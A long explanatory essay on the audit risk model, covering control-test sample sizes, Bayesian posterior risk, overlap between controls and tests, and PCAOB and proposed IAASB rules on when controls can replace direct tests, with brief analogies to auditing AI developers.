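If the wholesaler replaced its clerk with a program that recorded an invoice only when there was a shipping record, the auditor might need fewer tests, because a program treats identical cases identically as long as nobody alters it. But a programmer could switch the check off in June and restore it in December, and tests in May and January would miss the change. A successful test is therefore weak evidence about the days she didn't test unless the wholesaler has strong general IT controls, such as restrictions on who can change programs and data. The PCAOB's list of risks includes unauthorised changes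 to programs and IT staff with more access than their duties require.

### What a sample of 60 can show

Suppose the auditor tests 60 invoices with a tolerable rate of 5 percent, and that staff in fact skipped the matching on exactly 5 percent of all invoices. The chances of what she will find are:

| Deviations found | Chance of exactly this many | Chance of this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95^60 = 4.6% | 4.6% |
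| 1 | 60 × 0.05 × 0.95^59 = 14.5% | 19.2% |
| 2 | 1,770 × 0.05² × 0.95^58 = 22.6% | 41.7% |

One deviation can occur in any of the 60 invoices, and two can occur in any of 1,770 pairs. To keep the risk of accepting such a control below 5 percent, the auditor has to require a sample with no deviations.

Requiring zero deviations in 60 invoices also fails many adequate controls. If staff skip the matching on only 2 percent of invoices, the auditor has a 70 percent chance of finding at least one deviation. If she instead tests 95 invoices and allows one deviation, she keeps the risk of accepting a 5 percent deviation rate at 4.6 percent. The control with a 2 percent rate then passes 43 percent of the time, up from 30 percent.

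She can't get the same protection by starting with 60, finding one deviation and then testing 35 more. She would accept the control if the first 60 were clean, or if they contained one deviation and the next 35 were clean, which gives her a 7 percent chance of accepting it when the deviation rate is 5 percent. Leslie objected that if she tested another 5,000 invoices and found them all in order, the calculated risk would still be no lower than for 60 clean invoices, although one deviation in 5,060 is much better evidence. He argued that auditors should start from an explicit estimate of the deviation rate and revise it as evidence arrives, in which case it makes no difference whether they test the 95 invoices in one batch or two.

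The auditor also has to decide what counts as a deviation. If she can't find the document for an invoice in her sample, the PCAOB ordinarily requires her to count it as a deviation. If two controls work only in combination, she has to treat them as a single procedure. Suppose the clerk's matching protects the company only if a supervisor also approves the shipping record, and each step fails on 4 percent of invoices. Either control would meet a 5 percent limit on its own. But if the failures are independent, at least one step fails on 7.8 percent of invoices, so the combination exceeds the limit.

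In 2023 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the UK, reviewed the sampling methods of seven large firms. For a control that staff perform many times a day, the firms tested between 10 and 60 items, though they seldom used either extreme. If a sample of 10 contains no deviations, the auditor can be 90 percent confident only that the deviation rate is below about 21 percent. With a sample of 60, that limit falls to about 4 percent. Two firms let their staff plan for one deviation, which raised the sample from 25 items to 40.

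Samples are much smaller for controls that operate rarely. The firms tested two to four instances of a monthly control. If staff skipped the control in one of the twelve months, an auditor who tests two months has an 83 percent chance of missing it, and one who tests four has a 67 percent chance.

### Using one sample for two tests

The auditor can save work with a dual-purpose test, which uses the same invoices to test both the control and the sales figure. The PCAOB tells her to draw the larger of the two samples she would otherwise need, and expects her to have some reason beforehand to think that deviations are acceptably rare. If the wholesaler's auditor expects to set control risk at 50 percent, she needs about 370 selections for the sales figure and 60 for the control, so she draws 370. But she chose 370 by assuming the control works. If she finds too many deviations and has to return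 control risk to 100 percent, she needs 480 selections and is 110 short.

The method of selection also affects what a sample shows. In an example from Leslie, an auditor draws 95 items from an account. If every document has the same chance of selection, 43 of the 95 are worth $500 or less, compared with only 5 if every dollar has the same chance. Selecting by dollars suits the test of the sales figure, but the sample then mostly shows how staff treated large invoices.

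The FRC found that audit teams struggle with dual-purpose tests, which use one sample for two checks. In its example, a team needs 40 items to check an amount, but only 15 to check that the company's report of those items is reliable. The team should select 40 items and apply the second check to 15 of them. Some teams selected only the smaller number of items and used them for both checks.

### How 60 became a habit

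At a symposium in 1984, Leslie complained that auditors had made 60 the default sample size for control tests. He thought it was the most common size in the world, and objected that it had no connection with materiality. He called the habit the "5 & 5 gets ya 60" syndrome, because a 5 percent tolerable rate and a 5 percent sampling risk produce a sample of 60.

Leslie's example assumes that an auditor who tests 60 items and finds no control deviations will set control risk at 25 percent, which raises the allowable risk in her direct test from 5 to 20 percent. For a $10 million account with materiality of $100,000, her direct sample falls from 300 items to 160, a net saving of 80 after counting the 60 control tests. If materiality is $300,000, her direct sample falls only from 100 to 54, so the control tests add more items than they remove. Leslie also argued that controls must be more effective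 to keep errors below $100,000 than below $300,000. The auditor should therefore tolerate fewer deviations in the first case, but a fixed sample of 60 sets the same standard for both.

Kinney replied that the sample of 60 was only an example. SAP 54 had introduced the two 5 percent figures in 1972 as reasonable levels. SAS 39 later added the sample of 60 to show auditors who chose sample sizes by judgement that 5 or 10 items were far too few. Kinney noted that Leslie cited no evidence that 60 had become a worldwide standard. He thought that if it had, it had probably made samples larger, which was not necessarily bad.

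Large firms do not treat 60 as a universal sample size. Christensen and colleagues found samples of 22 to 59 in their survey, and the UK firms' range was wider. But Leslie's worry about habit has some support. The FRC reported that some firms at first struggled to explain how they had derived their sampling methods from statistical models, often because they had done so long ago. One of the seven firms did not base its control samples on a statistical model.

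### From deviations to control risk

If an auditor tests 60 invoices and finds that staff matched them all, she can say that staff probably skipped the matching on less than 5 percent of invoices. She still has to turn that into a figure for control risk, which the deviation rate doesn't determine.

Suppose the manager adds 40 false invoices of $10,000 each. They exceed the tolerable misstatement of $250,000 only if more than 25 get past the clerk. If the clerk skips 5 percent of invoices at random and stops every false one he checks, about two will get through, and the chance of more than 25 is practically zero. But if the manager forges shipping records, all 40 can get through even though the clerk matches every invoice and the deviation rate is zero. The manager may also tell the clerk to let those 40 through without matching them, and a sample of 60 would probably include none of them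 because they are so few. Control risk could therefore be close to zero when the deviation rate is 5 percent and close to 100 percent when the rate is near zero.

In ordinary accounting, errors are usually rarer than deviations, the cases where a control isn't followed. Suppose staff skip the matching on 5 percent of invoices, and 2 percent of invoices would be wrong without it. If skipped matching and errors are unrelated, only 0.1 percent of invoices are both unmatched and wrong. This reasoning fails when someone arranges for the control to lapse where the error is. Anyone who applies the model elsewhere, for instance to an AI developer's controls, would need separate evidence about how often deviations there lead to harm.

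Leslie wanted auditors to state how they expect deviations to relate to errors. He called this the "smoke/fire" method, with deviations as the smoke and errors as the fire. In one example he tolerates deviations worth three times materiality. If we apply that multiple to the wholesaler's tolerable misstatement of $250,000, the limit is $750,000 of unmatched invoices, or 1.9 percent of sales. The auditor would need about 160 dollar selections with no deviations to support that limit at a 5 percent risk. A tolerable rate of 5 percent would allow $2 million of unmatched sales, which would keep errors within $250,000 only if no more than one unmatched dollar in eight was false. An auditor who uses the 5 percent rate is assuming some such ratio, even if she hasn't thought about it.

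Kinney doubted that a fixed ratio was the only way to make this step. He also questioned whether anyone could estimate control risk separately from inherent risk. He compared the auditor to an airport security worker, who might be able to estimate the chance that a departing plane has a gun on board. The worker has never seen the airport without security, so he can't say how many passengers would carry guns without it, or what share of those guns the checks stop. Kinney preferred that auditors judge inherent and control risk together.

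The FRC found that in most firms' methods, staff choose only whether to rely on controls, and a central team has already decided how much that reduces the sample. In the FRC's illustration of how firms combine evidence, 60 percent confidence from controls is added to 30 percent from a sample to reach the 90 percent required for a high-risk balance. The audit risk equation instead multiplies the chances that each will miss a material error. If the controls miss it 40 percent of the time and the sample 70 percent, both miss it 28 percent of the time, which leaves 72 percent confidence. To reach 90 percent, the sample would have to miss the error no more than 25 percent of the time. At a tolerable rate of 5 percent, that takes 28 items instead of 7.

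## When the equation understates the risk

Multiplying the chances that the controls and the sample will miss an error is sounder than adding percentages of confidence, but the product can still be too low. One reason is that investors want to know the chance that an approved set of accounts is materially wrong, and the product is a different probability.

### The accounts that pass

If 1,000 companies had the kitchen-equipment wholesaler's inherent risk of 50 percent, control risk of 40 percent and detection risk of 25 percent, material false sales would arise at 500 of them. The controls would miss the false sales at 200 of those 500, and the auditors' tests would then miss them at 50 of the 200. Those 50 companies are 5 percent of the original 1,000, which matches the equation.

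But the auditors approve only some of the 1,000 sets of accounts. Their own tests find the errors at 150 companies. Suppose they also learn of the 300 companies whose controls caught a material error, and they set those accounts aside for more work. They then approve the accounts of the 500 companies that never had a material error and the 50 with errors that nobody caught. So 50 of the 550 approvals, or 9.1 percent, are wrong.

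That 9.1 percent is the posterior risk, the probability that a material error exists once the accounts have passed every test. The calculation applies Bayes's rule, which statisticians use to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. Accounts can pass in two ways. Either they contain a material error that everyone missed, which has a probability of IR × CR × AP × TD, or they never contained one, which has a probability of 1 − IR. The posterior risk is the first probability divided by the sum of both:

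posterior risk = (IR × CR × AP × TD) / (IR × CR × AP × TD + 1 − IR)

Leslie and two co-authors published this formula in 1979, and a study group of the Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants adopted it soon afterwards. In *Audit Risk Modelling*, Woodhead (1992) describes the plain product as the American and British approach and the posterior formula as the Canadian one.

To compare the two, Leslie fixed control risk at 30 percent, AP at 40 percent and TD at 25 percent, and varied only the inherent risk:

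| Inherent risk | Product | Posterior risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15% | 0.16% |
| 25% | 0.75% | 0.99% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| 75% | 2.25% | 8.3% |
| 90% | 2.7% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 3% | 100% |

The two measures are nearly equal when a material error is unlikely to begin with, but the gap between them grows quickly once an error is more likely than not. In the bottom row, the auditor is certain that an error exists, so if the tests find nothing, they must have missed it.

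An auditor who wants to hold the posterior risk to a target can solve the formula for TD:

TD = target × (1 − IR) / (IR × CR × AP × (1 − target))

For the wholesaler, with a target of 5 percent and no credit for analytical procedures, the posterior formula lowers TD from 25 percent to about 13 percent. At a tolerable rate of 5 percent, the auditor must examine 40 invoices instead of 28. The gap is wider in Leslie's example, where inherent risk is 75 percent and the target is 3 percent. The product allows a TD of 33 percent, which requires 22 invoices, while the posterior formula allows 8.6 percent, which requires 48.

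Leslie mainly objected to SAS 47, the standard that made inherent risk a separate factor. The older SAS 39 fixed inherent risk at 100 percent and so gave 3 percent in every row of the table, which was higher than the posterior risk for any client with an inherent risk up to about 50 percent. Once auditors could enter a lower inherent risk, they lost this margin of caution for safe clients and got an even lower risk figure for dangerous ones. Leslie rejected the defence that too much testing at most clients makes up for too little at a few, because investors who lose money in a failed company get nothing back from the careful audits of other companies.

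The product is safer if its inherent risk figures are read as standing for lower probabilities of error. Gillett (1994), in *Discussant's Response to "A Behavioral-Economics Approach to Auditors' Risk Assessments"*, worked out which inherent risk in the posterior formula gives the same detection risk as a given figure in the product. For an audit risk of 5 percent, entering 100 percent in the product is equivalent to entering 51 percent in the posterior formula. One firm's published settings of 50, 71 and 100 percent for low, moderate and high inherent risk are equivalent to 34, 43 and 51 percent. An auditor who uses the maximum setting for a client with a 50 percent chance of a material error therefore does enough testing. If she thinks the chance is above 51 percent, no setting in the product is high enough.

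Gillett was frustrated that so few auditors had moved to the Bayesian version, which takes little more work to calculate. The plain product is still in use. *Planning*, a chapter in the manual for the statistics program JASP for Audit, presents it as a way to reduce the confidence required from a sample.

Johnstone (1994), in *Audit risk in terms of probabilities*, argued that the two measures need not move together. With Leslie's numbers, an inherent risk of 50 percent gives a product (the measured audit risk) of 1.5 percent and a posterior risk (the chance that an approval is wrong) of 2.9 percent. If inherent risk rises to 90 percent and the auditor halves TD in response, the product falls to 1.35 percent, but the posterior risk rises fourfold to 12 percent.

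### Corrected errors and false alarms

The steep rise in Leslie's table depends on the auditor learning of every material error that the controls caught. If the wholesaler's clerk rejects the false invoices without the auditor finding out, the accounts are correct and the auditor approves them with the rest. Kinney noted that a more complete formula would count these accounts among those that pass, which changes the last part of the denominator from 1 − IR to 1 − (IR × CR). At an inherent risk of 25 percent, this lowers the posterior risk only from 0.99 to 0.80 percent.

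Kinney gave only that figure, but his correction matters far more when errors are likely. At an inherent risk of 75 percent, the posterior risk is 2.8 percent instead of 8.3, and at 100 percent it is 4.1 percent instead of 100. For the wholesaler it is 5.9 percent instead of 9.1. Which figure the auditor should use depends largely on whether she would have seen the errors the clerk caught. If the wholesaler keeps a reliable log of rejected invoices, and the log is empty although she expected false sales, she should use the higher figure, because either nobody tried to record a false sale or the clerk missed them all. If the clerk leaves no trace of what he rejects, she should use the lower figure.

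Kinney also made a correction in the other direction. The posterior formula assumes that correct accounts always pass, but analytical procedures and samples sometimes reject them. He supposed that analytical procedures reject 5 percent of correct accounts and samples reject 10 percent. Fewer correct accounts then pass, so misstated accounts make up a larger share of those that pass. The posterior risk rises from 0.99 to 1.16 percent at an inherent risk of 25 percent, and from 8.3 to 9.5 percent at 75 percent.

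Strict samples can produce far more false alarms than that. If 1 percent of the invoices in a ledger are false, the wholesaler's sample of 59 wrongly rejects it 45 percent of the time. Suppose the auditor thinks a ledger is equally likely to have 1 percent or 5 percent false invoices. After a clean sample, there is an 8.1 percent chance that it has 5 percent. That chance would be 4.6 percent if the better ledger had no false invoices and so always passed. More generally, Johnstone argues that an auditor can't interpret a pass or a failure without knowing both how often her test misses bad accounts and how often it rejects good ones.

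Kinney's practical answer to the most alarming rows of Leslie's table was that an auditor who strongly expects a material error would probably not test for its absence. She would estimate how large it is, so that the company could correct its accounts. At the wholesaler, she would project the false sales in her sample to the whole ledger and ask the managers to remove them. Barry Cushing and James Loebbecke, who published a critique of the audit risk model in 1983, likewise advised against using the SAS 39 version when a material error is likely.

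Leslie partly agreed. He suggested that an auditor who expects errors could start with a small sample and enlarge it if she found none, since a clean result would contradict her expectation. Most auditors instead enlarged a sample only when they found errors.

Estimating the error deals with cases where the auditor knows the client is a bad risk, and it would do the same for an AI auditor who expects to find dangerous knowledge left in a model. It doesn't help an auditor who has rated a bad client as a good one. Kinney acknowledged that all the formulas ignore such mistakes, such as setting control risk at 30 percent when it should be 50 percent. In the formula that simply multiplies the component risks, that mistake alone makes the true audit risk five-thirds of the stated risk.

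He still thought the equation did more good than harm. He had never heard a critic reject it for making samples too small, though he had heard of a firm that avoided it because it made them too large.

### Errors that fool both the controls and the auditor

In the equation, detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss an error that has got past the controls. An auditor seldom knows this chance. At best, she knows how often her tests miss errors in general, and errors that get past the controls may be harder to find than most.

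For an audit risk of 5 percent, with inherent risk at the maximum, control risk at 30 percent and no credit for analytical procedures, the PCAOB's table of allowable risks gives a TD of 16.7 percent, which is the allowable risk that the sample misses a material error. Out of 1,000 material errors, the controls would miss 300, and the sample would miss 167 if auditors used it on all 1,000. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, the sample misses a sixth of the 300 errors that reach it, or 50, and audit risk is 5 percent as planned. But if the controls also miss every error the sample would miss, the sample misses 167 of the 300, or 56 percent, and audit risk is 16.7 percent.

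Even a partial overlap can cause most of this increase in audit risk. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 errors are sales with forged shipping records, which fool both the clerk and the auditor. The totals stay the same if the clerk misses 200 of the other 900 errors and the sample would miss 67. If those remaining misses are unrelated, about 15 of the 900 get past both. Audit risk is then 11.5 percent, more than twice the planned level. Examining many more invoices could reduce the 15 to almost none, but the auditor would still miss the 100 forgeries. She would do better to write to the customers, because their answers don't depend on the shipping records.

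Overlap can also lower audit risk, which would be below 5 percent if the sample happened to be good at finding exactly the errors that the controls miss. An auditor could plan for this by aiming her tests at the errors the controls are worst at catching.

Cushing and Loebbecke argued that the dangerous kind of overlap was built into ordinary audits. Prinsloo (2008), in *The Development and Evaluation of Risk-Based Audit Approaches*, reports their argument that inherent risk, analytical procedures and tests of details all depend on the quality of the company's controls. Analytical procedures are the clearest example. An auditor who compares this year's sales with the trend of earlier years assumes that the earlier figures were right and that nobody has adjusted this year's to fit. Both assumptions are reasonable only when controls are good, so analytical procedures are less reliable when controls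 are poor, which is when the auditor needs them more. Cushing and Loebbecke concluded that auditors who ignore these links may accept a much higher risk than they intend.

Other researchers whom Prinsloo reviews added causes that affect several factors at once. Morton and Felix observed in 1991 that the integrity of a company's managers affects inherent, control and detection risk alike. Shibano objected in 1990 that the statistical theory behind the model leaves out the possibility that the client is trying to deceive the auditor. If a dishonest manager knows how the clerk and the auditor check a sale, he will choose a false sale that passes both checks rather than commit errors at random.

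Richard Dusenbury and two colleagues replied to the independence objection in the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000). They argued that auditors can still multiply the factors if they assess each one given the others. In their example, two firms have identical controls but one is inherently riskier, so the auditor should assign that firm a higher control risk.

A variation on the wholesaler's case shows why this doesn't count the same risk twice. Suppose a clerk misses one false invoice in ten, each false invoice is worth $10,000, and the company's tolerable misstatement is $250,000. If a manager submits 40 false invoices, about four get through, and the error is immaterial. If he submits 400, about 40 get through, and the error exceeds the limit. The clerk is equally careful both times, but control risk is close to zero in the first case and close to 100 percent in the second.

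Dusenbury and his colleagues found that auditors did adjust later assessments to earlier ones. Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, found that 124 auditors' ratings of inherent and control risk rose and fell together. It is reassuring that auditors notice the link, but these findings don't show that they adjust by the right amount.

Leslie dealt with part of the problem by separating preventive controls, which stop errors from happening, from detective controls, which find them afterwards. He combined the preventive controls with inherent risk into a single estimate of how likely an error was to occur, and used control risk only for the detective ones. With this change, auditors no longer have to imagine the company without its safeguards.

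He also warned against assuming that weak controls mean high inherent risk. A financial institution that left billions of dollars of securities on office tables would soon lose them, so it needs vaults and guards. A firm that makes concrete highway supports weighing at least two tons each would waste its money on a fence and attack dogs. An auditor who rated the second firm as high risk because its yard is open would do a great deal of unnecessary work. For a different assertion, such as valuation, the supports could carry the higher inherent risk, because the securities have published prices while the cost of the supports depends on imported steel, exchange rates and freight.

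Kinney doubted that auditors could separate the two groups so neatly. An airport X-ray machine detects guns, but it also leads passengers to leave their guns at home. He also feared that many auditors using the older equation had already allowed for inherent risk when they set control risk. If they now multiplied by a separate inherent risk, they would count inherent risk twice. At the wholesaler, an auditor might have reached a combined figure of 20 percent by multiplying a 50 percent inherent risk by a 40 percent control risk. If she enters that 20 percent as control risk and multiplies by 50 percent again, TD doubles from 25 to 50 percent and her sample shrinks from 28 invoices to 14.

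Judging inherent risk and controls together, as Kinney preferred, avoids this double credit. It does not solve the problem of the forged shipping records, because the overlap there is between the company's controls and the auditor's test.

### Errors close to the limit

In all the formulas so far, an account has either no error or an error of exactly the material amount. Real accounts often fall in between, and some have far larger errors. Leslie therefore recalculated the posterior risk for accounts with a range of possible error rates, giving each rate its own prior probability (its probability before the test).

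He set materiality at 3 percent of the account and assumed a sample of 115 items with no errors. An account with a 3 percent error rate has a 3 percent chance of producing such a clean sample (0.97^115), so the sample is as strong as the combined evidence from controls, analytical procedures and the test of details in his earlier example. For each possible error rate, he multiplied the prior probability by the chance of a clean sample. The posterior risk is the share of the sum of these products that comes from error rates above 3 percent.

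| Prior chance of a material error | Possible error rates | Posterior risk |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | zero or just over 3% | 0.99% |
| 25% | 0 to 5%, most often about 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 25% | 0 to 4%, most often about 3% | 4.3% |
| 50% | zero or just over 3% | 2.9% |
| 50% | evenly spread below 3%, or just over 3% | 8.3% |
| 75% | zero or just over 3% | 8.3% |
| 75% | 0 to 5.4%, most often 3% or a little more | 24.6% |

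The posterior risk rises because fewer acceptable accounts are free of error. Error-free accounts always pass, and they make up 75 percent of all accounts in the first row but only 2 percent in the third. An account with a 2.5 percent error rate is acceptable, but it produces a clean sample only 5.4 percent of the time, not much more often than an account just over the limit. About 13 percent of all accounts pass in the third row, compared with 76 percent in the first. Slightly fewer bad accounts pass in the third row, but they make up a larger share of the accounts that pass, as in the false-alarm problem but on a larger scale.

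A test's power function relates the size of an error to the chance that the test rejects the account. Woodhead, Dixon and Skerratt used it in *The impact of false rejection risk on posterior audit risk measurement* to study how false alarms and misses are connected. For a sample like Leslie's, the function rises smoothly, so an account with an error just below the material amount is almost as likely to be rejected as one with an error just above it. In Leslie's most extreme case, which he conceded was unrealistic, half the accounts have errors just below the material amount and half just above, and the posterior risk after a clean sample is still 49.9 percent.

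A spread of error rates can also lower the risk. In another of his tables, every rate from 0 to 9.9 percent is equally likely, so the prior chance of a material error is 70 percent. After a clean sample of 100, the posterior risk is 4.6 percent, whereas the two-state formula would give 10 percent for the same sample and prior. Many of the material error rates in this table are so high that the sample would almost certainly have found an error.

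The size of the surviving errors also matters. In the 4.3 percent case, almost 70 percent of the posterior risk comes from accounts with errors only just over the limit, which would harm investors hardly more than errors just under it.

Kinney doubted that a continuous range of errors would change relative sample sizes much. Follow-up studies of a two-state model he had published in 1975 had found no meaningful differences, and he thought the vagueness of auditors' estimates might matter more. His first point doesn't hold for every prior. In the 4.3 percent case, the auditor would need about 180 clean items instead of 115 to bring the risk down to 0.99 percent. But his point about vagueness is strong. Two plausible priors in the table both give a 25 percent chance of a material error, and few auditors could say which one described their client, yet one leads to a posterior risk of 1.7 percent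 and the other to 4.3 percent.

### Treating risk assessments as an earlier sample

Leslie proposed, among other remedies, a computer model in which the auditor would enter evidence from controls and analytical procedures as if it were an earlier sample. Derks, de Swart and colleagues (2025) use the same idea for inherent and control risk in *The Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence*, and provide free software for the calculations.

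In their example, an auditor wants to know whether more than 3 percent of a company's purchase orders carry an incorrect signature. She starts with a beta distribution, a curve showing how likely each possible error rate is. In the form they use, the chance that the rate exceeds p is (1 − p)^b. With no information, she would set b to 1, which makes every rate equally likely. But she has rated inherent and control risk as medium, which under her firm's guide would let her test 33 fewer orders. She treats those as 33 orders already found correct and sets b to 34. The chance that more than 3 percent of the orders are wrong is then 0.97^34, or 35.5 percent. She examines 99 orders and finds no errors, which raises b to 133 and lowers the chance to 0.97^133, or 1.7 percent.

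Derks and colleagues calculate a Bayes factor to separate the strength of the sample evidence from the auditor's initial opinion. It measures how many times more likely the sample result is if the error rate is acceptable than if it is too high. The odds that the rate was acceptable were 1.82 to 1 before the sample and about 58 to 1 after it. Dividing the second by the first gives a Bayes factor of about 31, which counts as very strong evidence on the scale they use.

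They prefer this to the usual p-value, which is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis under test is true. They assume that hypothesis is that the error rate is no more than 3 percent. Ninety-nine clean orders give no reason to reject it, but failing to reject a hypothesis is not evidence for it. This criticism has less force when the auditor tries to reject the opposite hypothesis, as she does with the sampling formula used for the wholesaler. If 3 percent of the orders were wrong, a sample of 99 would be entirely clean only 4.9 percent of the time, so a clean sample is evidence for a lower rate. But it doesn't give her the probability that the rate is acceptable, which is what she would like to report.

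The Bayesian method also makes it easier to extend a sample, as Leslie wanted. Derks and colleagues note that if the auditor finds one error among the 99, most audit guides would have her examine at least 99 more, for a total of at least 198. In the Bayesian calculation she can continue to 156, or stop wherever the evidence is strong enough. But she needs a prior to start from, and past audits are one source. In *Practical Benefits of Discounting Historical Audit Samples using Normalized Power Priors*, Derks, Mensink and colleagues propose using samples from earlier years at less than full weight.

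The purchase order example shows how much the prior can matter. If the auditor had given no credit for inherent and control risk and started with b at 1, the same 99 clean orders would leave a 4.8 percent chance that the rate is too high, instead of 1.7 percent. The Bayes factor would still rise from 31 to about 650, because the flat prior gives most of its weight to very high error rates that a clean sample easily rules out. A larger Bayes factor can therefore accompany a higher posterior risk. The whole difference in posterior risk comes from 33 uninspected purchase orders, which represent the auditor's judgement of the company and its controls.

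## How far rules and practice let controls stand in for direct tests

Under the audit risk equation, an auditor could skip direct tests altogether if, for example, inherent risk is 50 percent, control risk is 10 percent and she accepts an audit risk of 5 percent. US rules forbid this, because the PCAOB's AS 2301 requires direct tests for every relevant assertion of every significant account, whatever the auditor thinks of the controls. An account is significant, and an assertion about it is relevant, if there is a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement before considering controls.

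### The minimum in US rules

The rule sets no minimum number of items to test. Direct tests include analytical procedures precise enough to catch a material error, so for a low-risk assertion the auditor may not need a sample. Suppose the kitchen-equipment wholesaler rents a warehouse for $50,000 a month. The auditor can read the lease, multiply the monthly rent by twelve and compare the result with the recorded rent of $600,000.

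For significant risks, which need special attention in the audit, the auditor must also perform tests of details, which examine individual items. The PCAOB counts every fraud risk as significant. If managers at the wholesaler might invent sales, the auditor has to examine individual sales even if the clerk matched every invoice and the year's total looks plausible.

Her tests must also respond specifically to the risk. If she suspects forged shipping records, for example, she should write to customers instead of tracing more sales to those records. She could also move her tests closer to the end of the year or use software to check every sale in the account.

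The board says auditors still need to do some direct testing even when controls are good, because managers can override controls and the people who operate them make mistakes and errors of judgement. It therefore expects more direct evidence for assertions especially exposed to either problem.

Illustrative numbers show how much override can matter. Suppose the wholesaler's controls miss only 5 percent of the material errors that ordinary staff make, but managers cause one material error in five and the controls miss all of those because managers can override them. Control risk is then 0.8 × 5 percent + 0.2 × 100 percent, or 24 percent. Even if the controls caught every staff error, control risk would fall only to 20 percent.

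An auditor who considered only the clerk's record might set control risk at 5 percent. If her target audit risk were also 5 percent, the equation would then require no direct tests, even with inherent risk at 100 percent. But her true audit risk would be 24 percent. With the correct control risk and a tolerable rate of 5 percent, she would need to examine 31 invoices, using a method that could expose a manager's forgery.

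The PCAOB also requires three procedures aimed at override. At the wholesaler, they might work like this:

- The auditor examines journal entries and other adjustments, where she might find a sale that a manager added directly to the ledger on the last day of the year.
- She reviews accounting estimates for bias. Managers might choose a low figure for unpaid debts, another for warranty claims and a third for returned goods. Each could be defensible, but together they could add a material amount to profit.
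- She asks whether large or unusual transactions have a genuine business purpose. A $3 million sale of ovens in late December to a company owned by a director's brother would need an explanation, especially if he could return them in January.

These procedures are less useful if managers can predict them. A manager who knows that the auditor always examines invoices above $10,000 can keep false ones at $9,000. The board therefore tells auditors to vary their work from year to year, for example by testing accounts they would normally leave alone, picking unusually small items or arriving unannounced.

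Controls can replace some direct testing when the auditor does part of her work early. Suppose she confirms customers' debts in October. She has to cover the remaining months with further direct tests, or with direct tests combined with tests of controls, because she can't assume that the December balance is right just because the controls worked in October. She must also compare the October and year-end balances and investigate unusual changes. If the October work turned up unexpected errors, she has to reconsider her risk assessments and may have to repeat the tests at year end.

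However good the controls are, the auditor must reconcile the financial statements with the underlying records and examine material adjustments that the company made while preparing the statements. Otherwise, she could test the sales ledger thoroughly and still miss a large sum that the finance director added to the published accounts but not to the ledger.

### When direct tests can't do the job alone

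Direct tests can't always replace tests of controls either. Besides records that exist only in electronic form, the PCAOB gives the example of accounting estimates from models or processes so complex that no direct test of the result would be enough. In such cases, the auditor must test the controls.

A bank's estimate of future loan losses might be such a case. The auditor can recalculate the total and compare past estimates with actual losses, but no document from outside the bank can confirm what borrowers will fail to repay. She may need to know who can change the model's assumptions, who approves the changes and whether the bank checks the data it feeds into the model.

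Even a simple direct test may depend on controls. If the wholesaler's auditor draws her sample from a computer-generated list of unpaid invoices, she needs to know that the list is complete and accurate. When her procedures rely on the company's information in this way, she may have to test the controls over that information.

Suppose the auditor's direct tests would miss 20 percent of material errors however many records she checked, because altered records look the same as genuine ones. With inherent risk at 100 percent and no credit for analytical procedures, she can keep audit risk at 5 percent only if control risk is no higher than 25 percent. If the controls are worthless, her audit risk is 20 percent, and a larger sample will not lower it. She would need a different kind of evidence, which may not exist.

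In such cases, the board expects the auditor's evidence about the controls to be more persuasive. Misjudging the controls does more damage when her direct tests can show less.

### The international proposal

Paragraph 18 of ISA 330, the current international standard on responding to risks, requires direct tests for each material class of transactions, account balance and disclosure, whatever the auditor's risk assessment. The IAASB now proposes to remove this requirement. According to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), the board approved the draft unanimously in June. The IAASB (2026) published the draft on 5 August and is accepting comments until 15 December.

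Australia's auditing standards board (AUASB) summarises the draft in its consultation paper *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). Two of the changes would let auditors do fewer direct tests, for different reasons.

The first concerns large accounts in which the auditor sees no risk of a material error. Suppose the wholesaler owns a second warehouse, bought years ago for $5 million. That is ten times materiality, so paragraph 18 requires some direct test, such as checking that the company still holds the title. Under the proposal, an auditor who identified no risk of material misstatement could skip the test, though she would have to record her reasoning.

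A US auditor wouldn't have to test the warehouse account directly either if she saw no reasonable possibility of a material error in it, because it would not count as significant. But she would have to consider the account's size before reaching that view. The IAASB (2026) asks specifically about items that are "material but not significant" in its survey of investors and lenders.

The second change departs further from US rules. When the auditor does identify a risk of material misstatement in an assertion, the proposal would allow her to respond with tests of controls alone if three conditions hold:

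- Inherent risk is not at the higher end of the spectrum.
- The risk is not a significant risk.
- The controls reduce the risk to an acceptably low level.

The draft states these conditions in words, but the equation shows roughly how demanding they could be. Without direct tests, detection risk is 100 percent, so inherent risk times control risk must not exceed the allowable audit risk. If the allowable audit risk is 5 percent and inherent risk is 50 percent, control risk can be at most 10 percent, which is the bottom of the range the AICPA's guide suggests for controls that deserve substantial reliance. If inherent risk is 25 percent, control risk can be as high as 20 percent.

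The wholesaler's auditor couldn't use this option for invented sales, which are a fraud risk and therefore a significant risk. She might use it for the monthly wages of warehouse staff, if a well-tested payroll program calculates them and few people can change the pay rates.

The same conditions would probably rule out relying on controls alone for an AI developer's claim that its model can't help someone build a weapon. Under the international rules, inherent risk depends partly on how large an error could be, and an error here could be very serious. An auditor who followed these rules by analogy would have to test the model itself, even under the looser proposal.

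The draft keeps the existing rule that an auditor who responds to a significant risk only with direct tests must include tests of details, because the AUASB summary treats analytical procedures alone as insufficient. It also tightens the definition of a substantive analytical procedure. The auditor's expectation must be precise enough to detect a misstatement, and the auditor must investigate any difference between the recorded amount and that expectation above a set threshold. The threshold can't exceed performance materiality, the reduced amount that auditors use in planning to allow for smaller errors adding up.

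The precision of the auditor's comparison would affect the credit she takes for analytical procedures in the equation. Suppose the wholesaler's auditor expects sales of $39 million, the ledger shows $40 million, and she has set performance materiality at $350,000. She can't treat the $1 million difference as close enough, even though it is only 2.5 percent of sales, because it exceeds performance materiality. A looser comparison could still add to her other evidence, but it would not count as a substantive analytical procedure.

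### Why the board wants the change

The main argument for removing paragraph 18 is that auditors should match their work to the risks. New Zealand's standard-setter, the XRB, gives this reason in its consultation paper *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026), explaining that the IAASB wants to reinforce the more robust risk assessment that ISA 315 now requires. If an auditor has carefully concluded that an account carries no risk of a material error, the compulsory test takes time that she could spend on a riskier account.

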